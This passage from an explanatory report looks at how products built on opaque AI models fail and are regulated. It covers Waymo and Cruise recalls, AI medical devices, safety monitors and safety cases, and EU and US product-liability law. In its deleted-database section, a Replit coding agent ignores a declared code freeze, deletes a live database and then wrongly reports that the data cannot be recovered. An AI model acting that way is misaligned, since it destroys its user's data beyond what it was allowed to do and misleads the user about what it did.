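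From the recordings, Exponent could reach only the third of Liu and Chen's four levels of evidence, the location of the error. The recordings could not show why the system had lost track of the woman, and opacity may well have contributed to this gap in the evidence. But Cruise could fix the car's response without knowing why, because a car that stays still after hitting a person is safer whatever caused the error.

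Cruise states that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. One of the DMV's reasons was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

In both accidents, investigators learned from the logs when the system went wrong, and from its design why it then reacted badly. This is evidence that people can explain some failures of such products, even though the logs did not explain the models themselves.

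### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, which the manufacturer must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its driverless cars, so it can usually carry out a recall by updating their software. These are six of its recalls since May 2025:

| Reported | Vehicles | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
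| May 2025 | 1,212 | The car could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software, already in use since November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | The car could pass a stopped school bus | New software, but incidents continued |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, the car could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | The car could drive into a freeway construction zone at speed | New software, but similar incidents followed |
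| November 2026 | 4,488 | The car could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it | No freeway driving until Waymo has a repair |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | The car could respond wrongly to officers directing traffic | New software |

The number of vehicles in a recall shows how widely a company has installed the faulty software, not how much harm the software has done. In an ordinary recall, perhaps a few per cent of the cars have the bad part, but a software bug is present in every car that runs the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers the May 2025 recall, estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect.

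The flood recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and went ahead anyway. The fault was therefore in the decision to continue. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made similar incidents less likely while engineers worked on a final repair, but it did not correct the fault.

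The school-bus fault may also have come from a deliberate design choice. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn the arm. The report links this to features Waymo had built to avoid holding up priority vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

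Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, shortly before it filed the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation a year later because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to establish whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March, and that the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents.

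On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving and took some countermeasures, but on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the fault as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

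In the first fault, the car recognizes the construction zone but responds badly, as it did with the flood, while in the second it fails to recognize the zone at all. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell how much each fault contributed or whether it arose in a model or in written code.

Waymo's repair dealt with both possibilities. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June. Yet between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents involving closed lanes. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

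In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV then banned the company's cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the department as calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. It says that nobody was hurt in the eleven closed-lane incidents and that there were no collisions.

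Waymo's other November recall did follow a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

The repeated failures are consistent with opaque models being hard to repair, but they don't prove that opacity was the cause. Road closures vary widely, and a program written entirely as readable rules might also need several corrections. Whatever the cause, Waymo's tests before the June and November updates missed closures that its cars soon encountered.

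The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. A human driver who misreads a set of cones is usually the only one to do so, but cars with the same software can all make that mistake until someone changes the software, closes the road properly or keeps the cars away.

### Medical devices

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Their 2025 study in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of the devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

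Such early recalls suggest that the makers had not tested the devices enough. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, which FDA rules often allow. A maker can still run a trial when a model is opaque, and opacity arguably makes the trial more important, because engineers have less other evidence that the model will work on new patients. The study does not show how many of the recalls were due to a model, since the devices' ordinary software and physical parts can also fail.

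Reuters also investigated injuries, focusing particularly on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Before the addition, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* puts the number of reports of malfunctions and injuries at 100 or more. Some patients have sued, alleging that the system misled their surgeons about where an instrument was.

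Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that AI caused any injury, according to Ground News' summary of the Reuters article.

A lack of records is a bigger obstacle than opacity to finding out which side is right about a particular operation. If the device had saved the patient's scans, its sensor readings and the position it displayed, engineers could compare the displayed position with the real one without understanding the model's weights. They could then run the older software on the same recording if the display was wrong. If the old version gave the correct position, that would be good evidence that the software change had caused the error. The FDA reports contain no such recordings, so they leave open whether the model failed, another part of the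 system failed or the surgeon made a mistake.

Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mention problems with software or algorithms. In one example from MedBound Times, software misidentified parts of a fetus's body in ultrasound images. The true share could be higher, because a doctor who files a report may see that a result was wrong without knowing which part of the device produced it.

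### A deleted database

Software agents can destroy property without any physical accident. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit to build a business application. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes, but the agent ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then incorrectly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore the database.

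The record of the commands made clear what had happened, but not why the model produced them. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned no results, but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of the cause.

Opacity was part of the problem, because Lemkin could not check in advance whether the model would obey the freeze. The damage also required an ordinary design decision to let the agent change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate the databases that agents work on from those that customers depend on. An agent that misreads an instruction can then delete only a test copy.

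### Why incident counts are weak evidence of risk

Comparing risks requires a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as miles driven or operations performed. For most of these products, only the incidents are public. The 19 school-bus violations by Waymo's cars in Austin would be about 1% of encounters if the cars had met 2,000 stopped buses, and about 0.01% if they had met 200,000.

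The TruDi reports also don't show how many operations used the device. There were eight reports in about three years, or fewer than three a year, and then at least 100 in the next four or five years, or at least 20 a year. That is a roughly eightfold increase. If surgeons used TruDi eight times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change, but if they used it no more than before, the rate also rose eightfold.

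Reporting is also uneven, and not only for car crashes. In medicine, many failures probably go unreported because nobody notices them or connects them with the device. Publicity and lawsuits, however, can prompt many reports about one product. Schools that have seen a video of a robotaxi passing a bus are more likely to search their own recordings for similar incidents.

NHTSA began looking into the school-bus problem in October 2025, only weeks before Waymo finished its update, and the fleet has grown since. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if it had made each encounter much safer. The later incidents still show that the update did not eliminate the problem, whatever the rate, just as one wrong date shows that next_date has a bug.

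An incident in the records may not be the product's fault. NHTSA lists one injury in its investigation of a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The entry records the injury, but not whether a careful human driver could have avoided the child. In the Cruise accident, a human driver hit the woman first, and in the Tempe accident, a person was supposed to be watching the road.

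The alternative to each product also causes harm. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, surgeons injured patients before TruDi used machine learning, and programmers deleted live databases by mistake before there were AI agents. For driving, researchers can compare injury rates using Waymo's mileage and police records. Patients choosing between surgery with an AI-assisted device and surgery with an older one have no comparable figures.

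## How can a product be made safe when its model cannot be fully checked?

Cruise made its robotaxis safer without knowing why one of them had lost track of the woman it hit. Engineers can apply the same approach to a whole product by assuming that the model will sometimes be wrong and designing the rest of the product so that a wrong output rarely hurts anyone. The idea is older than machine learning. Cars, for example, have two separate brake circuits because either one may leak.

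### Limits, checks and fallbacks

A manufacturer can keep the product away from conditions in which the model performs badly. For a self-driving car, it defines an operational design domain, such as city streets in dry weather, and the car does not drive itself anywhere else. Waymo narrowed its domain after the flood and again when it stopped freeway driving, both times before it had a final fix. The car or its supervisor has to detect when the car is about to leave the domain, which can be as hard as the original task.

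Engineers can also check the model's output with a monitor, a separate program that is simple enough to read. For example, a few lines of code can calculate a vehicle's stopping distance and brake if radar shows an object too close ahead, whatever the camera model has reported. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor called FAME, which compares an AI component's behaviour with formal specifications and puts the system into a safe state if the component violates one. But monitors can check only what engineers can specify. Engineers can write a rule that an object must not vanish between two camera frames, but not one that defines which pixels show a person.

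Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects danger once in 100,000 checks, the car will make a needless emergency stop about every three hours. Uber programmed its one-second delay to avoid such stops.

Redundancy means having a spare, such as a second computer that takes over when the first breaks. This protects well against parts that fail at random, but not against a learned mistake if both computers run the same weights, because both will misread the same image.

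When something goes wrong, the product needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the faulty part. A car can usually stop, and a surgical navigation system can warn the surgeon that the instrument's position is unknown. Few fallbacks are safe in every situation. Pulling over was usually a reasonable fallback for Cruise's cars, but one car dragged a person underneath it while pulling over.

### How much does a monitor help?

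Suppose a model misses 1 hazard in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of hazards. If the two fail independently, the monitor also catches 99% of the model's misses, and the share that gets past both is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is 1 hazard in 100,000, or 10 in a million. But the hazards that the model misses are not typical ones. They may be unusually hard to see, and therefore hard for the monitor too. In this example, 2% of the hazards occur in poor visibility:

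| Visibility | Hazards | Model misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 980,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Poor | 20,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 320 |

The model still misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the monitor still catches 99% of all hazards, but 320 hazards now get past both instead of 10, because the monitor catches only 68% of the model's misses. The two fail independently within each row, but poor visibility makes hazards harder for both to detect. If they have learned the same mistake, the monitor may catch none of the model's misses.

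The example also shows how valuable a restricted domain can be. If the car never drives in poor visibility, only about 1 hazard in 2.4 million gets past both the model and the monitor. But the manufacturer first has to discover that visibility is the problem, and the model's opacity makes that harder.

Testing can reveal whether the model and its monitor fail together, but it takes a long time. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch 300 of the model's misses in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it overlooks fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The model misses 1 hazard in 1,000, so collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 hazards. Showing that the complete car misses fewer than 1 hazard in 100,000 also takes 300,000 hazards. The monitor makes the car safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing unless engineers have other grounds for believing that the failures are independent. A monitor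 with a different sensor and hand-written code gives them better grounds than a second neural network trained on the same images.

### Releasing a new version

A company can limit the harm from an unknown fault by installing a new version in a few cars first. Suppose the fault causes one collision per 100,000 miles. Fifty cars that each drive 200 miles a day have a 95% chance of at least one such collision within 30 days. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, the same fault would cause about eight collisions on the first day. The trial would probably miss a fault that causes one collision per 10 million miles, because the chance of such a collision in that month is only 3%.

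The company therefore has to keep monitoring the product after the full release. Cases where the model and the monitor disagree are especially useful, because they can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Monitoring also matters for products that use another company's language model. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the supplier may release a version that changes the product's behaviour without a visible change to the product's own code. Zhou recommends separate tests for the guardrails that restrict the model, the software that manages its requests, and the surrounding application.

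If monitoring reveals a fault, the company can recall the product, go back to the old version or narrow the operational design domain.

### Building a safety case

The manufacturer still has to show that these protections together are enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that the car brakes in time for pedestrians on city streets. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result.

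Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide standard patterns for such arguments and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process, which has six stages and results in 34 pieces of evidence, to an emergency braking system for pedestrians. For a model of this kind, the stages could look like this:

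1. **Scope:** engineers describe the car, where it will drive and how the model could contribute to an accident.
2. **Requirements:** they turn this into measurable targets, for example that the model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000.
3. **Data:** they decide what the images must include, such as people at night, and check the collection against that list.
4. **Training:** developers train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
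5. **Verification:** testers measure the model's performance on images that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment:** engineers install the model with its monitors and fallbacks and test the complete system.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) emphasises that the model's safety case makes sense only as part of the safety case for the whole car. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable in a car with a good monitor but not in one without.

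Carmakers also use several standards, each for a different source of danger. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with functions that work correctly but are inadequate. ISO 21448 therefore covers the braking network that did all its arithmetic correctly but still failed to brake. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product without prescribing particular methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive the model's requirements from sources including the car's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered in use.

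One of the weakest points is deriving an acceptable error rate for the model from an acceptable risk for the car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done this. No one has done it for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

Some invented figures show why the step is difficult. Suppose the limit is one pedestrian death per 100 million miles, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 miles, and one in ten pedestrians the car fails to detect will die. In 100 million miles, the car meets 100,000 such pedestrians and can fail to detect at most 10. If the monitor catches 99% of the model's misses, the model may miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If the monitor catches only 68%, the model may miss no more than about 1 in 3,200. The model's allowed miss rate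 therefore changes more than thirtyfold depending on the share of misses the monitor catches, which the manufacturer can hardly measure.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes generating and validating evidence about the data and the model under AMLAS as complex and resource-intensive. If nobody thinks to include people against dark backgrounds in the data, the safety case can appear complete and still be wrong.

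### Are good results enough without an explanation?

A safety case for an opaque model depends mainly on measured results, because engineers cannot explain how the model works. Doctors have long accepted such evidence. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not.

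Defenders of black-box models conclude that hospitals should choose whichever model does best in careful trials, and use it only for the task it was tested on. If a hospital rejects the more accurate model because nobody can read it, some patients will get an avoidable misdiagnosis. Some defenders call the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice".

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a model benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output. If they misinterpret a black box or refuse to use it, a less accurate model they understand may save more lives.

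A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

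Defenders of black boxes reply that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the error would have been to use it for a different decision without a trial. They add that a readable model can encourage the same error, because people may mistake a correlation they can see for a cause.

That is a good answer for this case, but a trial of the new use could have harmed patients before it revealed the problem, whereas a doctor could spot the odd effect of asthma in a readable model beforehand. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because patients take the same molecule that researchers tested, while a company may retrain its model after the trial. Evidence from results is most convincing for a model that stays the same, has one narrow use and makes errors that people notice quickly. It is much weaker for rare disasters, which may not occur in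 any trial of a practical size. Where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, as with the stroke models, it is hard to see a reason to use the opaque one.

### What regulators require

Current rules rely mostly on measured results. The EU's AI Act, the FDA's policy on planned changes to medical devices and the EU's Machinery Regulation do not require that anyone can read a model's weights. Their main requirements are:

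| Rules | Testing | Logging | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | A documented plan to collect and analyse performance data |
| FDA (planned changes) | Tests of each change by a method the FDA has authorised | Documentation of changes | The FDA may require notification if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan |
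| Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment, plus an outside assessment of certain learned safety components | Safety decisions for one year, safety software versions for five | Duties like those in the AI Act, due by August 2028 |

The AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, calls for "probabilistic thresholds" in testing, so it allows for tests that give only approximate assurance. It sets no figure and leaves the company to choose thresholds that suit the product's purpose. Training data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". People must be able to stop the system safely, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make it robust. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans.

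National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Cars and aircraft are outside most of the Act's direct duties because they have their own safety laws.

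The same regulation lets companies keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the deadline, unless they significantly change its design. It could be hard to decide whether retraining counts as such a change, because retraining may alter every weight while leaving the design documents almost unchanged.

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation to change a medical device, including by retraining its model, if the change could significantly affect safety. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead submit a plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures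 as parts of the method. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Such a plan suits opaque models because the manufacturer commits to a test before knowing the result. But a plan that requires only a minimum average accuracy could allow regressions, so the manufacturer should also have to count them.

The rules for devices that use generative AI, such as language models, are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

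The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It prohibits autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour from acting outside their "defined task and movement space", which is a legal version of an operational design domain, and requires that people be able to correct these machines at any time. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether this requirement covers a model whose weights stay fixed after sale.

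In 2026 lawmakers removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules to avoid overlaps. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that how well these requirements work will depend on their wording, which the Commission has yet to adopt.

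## Who has to prove that an opaque product was defective?

Courts use product liability law to decide who pays for injuries that safety rules fail to prevent. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, but the injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or fails a comparable legal test, even if nobody can find a bug in it.

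Suppose a home robot carrying a pot of hot soup runs into its owner while she is kneeling on the kitchen floor to pick up a spoon. It scalds her arm and breaks her laptop. She can prove this damage with a doctor's report and the broken laptop, even if the robot is opaque.

Proving a defect is harder. She doesn't know whether the camera model missed her, the brakes failed or soup splashed onto a lens. The manufacturer has the recordings and the software, and may call them trade secrets. A court can order the manufacturer to hand them over, but even an expert with all the weights couldn't tell from them how the robot treats people on the floor.

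Causation is also hard to prove. A training set with hardly any images of kneeling people is plausibly defective, but the model may have missed her because of glare from a window instead. An expert would have to retrain the model to settle this by Zeller's standard.

In an American civil case, a person injured by a robot usually has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true. She also doesn't have to find the bug if she can show that the robot as a whole was unsafe, so opacity obstructs her less than it obstructs the engineer who has to repair the model. Opacity matters more when a product without a defect could also have failed. The manufacturer might argue that its robots hit someone only once in ten million encounters and are safer than a person doing the same job. She can't estimate that rate well from one accident, and the manufacturer holds the data from all the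 other robots.

### What changes in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply if the robot was on the market before then.

The directive defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that supplied the robot's camera model can therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. The owner can claim for the scald and for any medically recognised psychological harm. She can claim for the laptop unless she used it only for work. She can also claim for lost family photographs, but not for lost work files. These rules do not cover damage to the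 robot itself.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can keep them confidential during and after the case. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. These orders help with test results and incident reports, but the manufacturer can't supply an explanation of the model's weights, because nobody has one.

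It is also unclear whether the claimant could make the manufacturer run new tests, because the duty to disclose covers evidence the manufacturer already has. According to the law firm Covington (2025), Denmark's draft law lets courts order new documents that compile existing information, while Finland's does not require anyone to create new material.

The directive leaves the burden of proof with the injured person but tells courts to presume a defect or a causal link in these situations:

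| The court presumes | If | For example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds the camera recording |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | The robot lacks a required emergency stop |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use caused the damage | The robot drives into someone in plain view |
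| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A robot that is bad at detecting people on the floor hits one |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Experts can't interpret the weights, but other owners report similar collisions |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The last one fits opaque models best, because it applies when the owner faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". The owner must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the directive doesn't put a percentage on "likely". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether the directive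 allows their wording.

A presumption of defect shifts the difficulty of proof to the manufacturer, whose engineers can't read the weights either. They could rebut it with a recording that shows a child pushing the robot into the owner, or by replaying the camera images and showing that the model detected the owner. But if the replay shows that the model failed to detect her, a million successful tests won't prove that the robot was safe in this situation. Opacity makes proof harder for whichever side has to provide it, and it seems fair to put more of that burden on the company that chose the model and kept the records.

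The manufacturer also remains responsible for software updates under its control, so it can't escape liability by showing that the robot worked when it was sold and that a later update introduced the fault. However, a court cannot call the robot defective solely because a better version exists. A retrained model that detects kneeling people does not by itself prove that the old model was defective.

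### Could anyone have discovered the fault?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This must also hold for the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates.

Testing can reveal faults that nobody could have found by reading the weights, so a model's opacity may not be enough to establish this defence. If the robot misses one kneeling person in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 kneeling people has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The manufacturer's failure to think of such a trial would not be enough either, because the directive refers to the "objective state" of knowledge. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the similar defence in the old directive depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the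 industry's usual practice.

The answer is less clear for a fault that appears once in 100 million encounters, or only under a combination of conditions that nobody would think to test. A tester could discover it in principle, but perhaps only by luck. Courts might follow the reasoning in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the manufacturer the defence because the danger of cracked bottles was well known, even though inspection had not found this crack. An injured person could similarly argue that neural networks are well known to make unexplained mistakes. The analogy is imperfect because a cracked bottle departs from its design, while every copy of the robot has the same weights.

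Member states can also abolish or restrict the defence within limits. Covington lists nine that have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft does not provide for it.

### How far have member states got?

Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive when Reed Smith surveyed all 27 states in late summer 2026. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

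Germany has since adopted its law to implement the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that parliament passed it on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had published only a ministerial draft, and Bulgaria had not sent its draft to parliament by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The directive does not apply directly in member states, so an owner in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law at first. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products that reach the market after 8 December.

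In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over someone's fault, such as a care home's careless use of the robot. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates what companies must do before and after they sell a system, and does not give an injured person a general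 claim for compensation.

### How American courts test a design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects, such as a cracked wheel on one robot, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Every copy of a model has the same learned mistakes, so an injured person will usually claim that the design was defective.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The robot's owner can argue that nobody expects a kitchen robot to run into people. The risk-utility test weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, requires the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design that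 would have reduced the risk. Some states have adopted this requirement, but others, including Florida, have not.

The requirement is awkward for an opaque model, because an expert would have to train another model and check it for regressions. An alternative outside the model is much easier to defend. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and slows down at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs

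1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs only about 8 centimetres. The expert can propose this lower speed for hot liquids, or a bumper that cuts the motors on contact, without explaining anything about the weights.

Sometimes the owner does not need to identify a particular defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer one if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. The doctrine would probably apply if a new, unmodified robot drove into a person in a well-lit kitchen. The inference is weaker if the robot is five years old and runs another company's add-on, or if even a product without a defect would sometimes make the same mistake, as when reading a difficult medical image.

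Courts faced this problem with conventional software too. In 2013, a federal court in California let a claim over unexpected acceleration in a Toyota car go to a jury even though the experts had not identified the exact software fault.

### Two cases from Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for a phone. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

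The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and monitored drivers better. Both measures are outside the model, so the plaintiffs did not have to explain a neural network to win. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber, a business association, and other groups asked the court to vacate the verdict. The Chamber objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in cars. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court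 to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

Dividing responsibility by percentages also affects what victims can collect. If $42.6 million is 33% of the compensation, the total is about $129 million. Under the EU directive, another person's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so the manufacturer would have to pay the total and then try to recover part of it from the driver.

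*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned software alone. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling is an early decision by one trial court and does not bind other courts.

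### Proposals for harder cases

In both cases, the injured side could point to design choices that people can understand. Legal scholars have proposed changes for cases where the only apparent fault is in the model.

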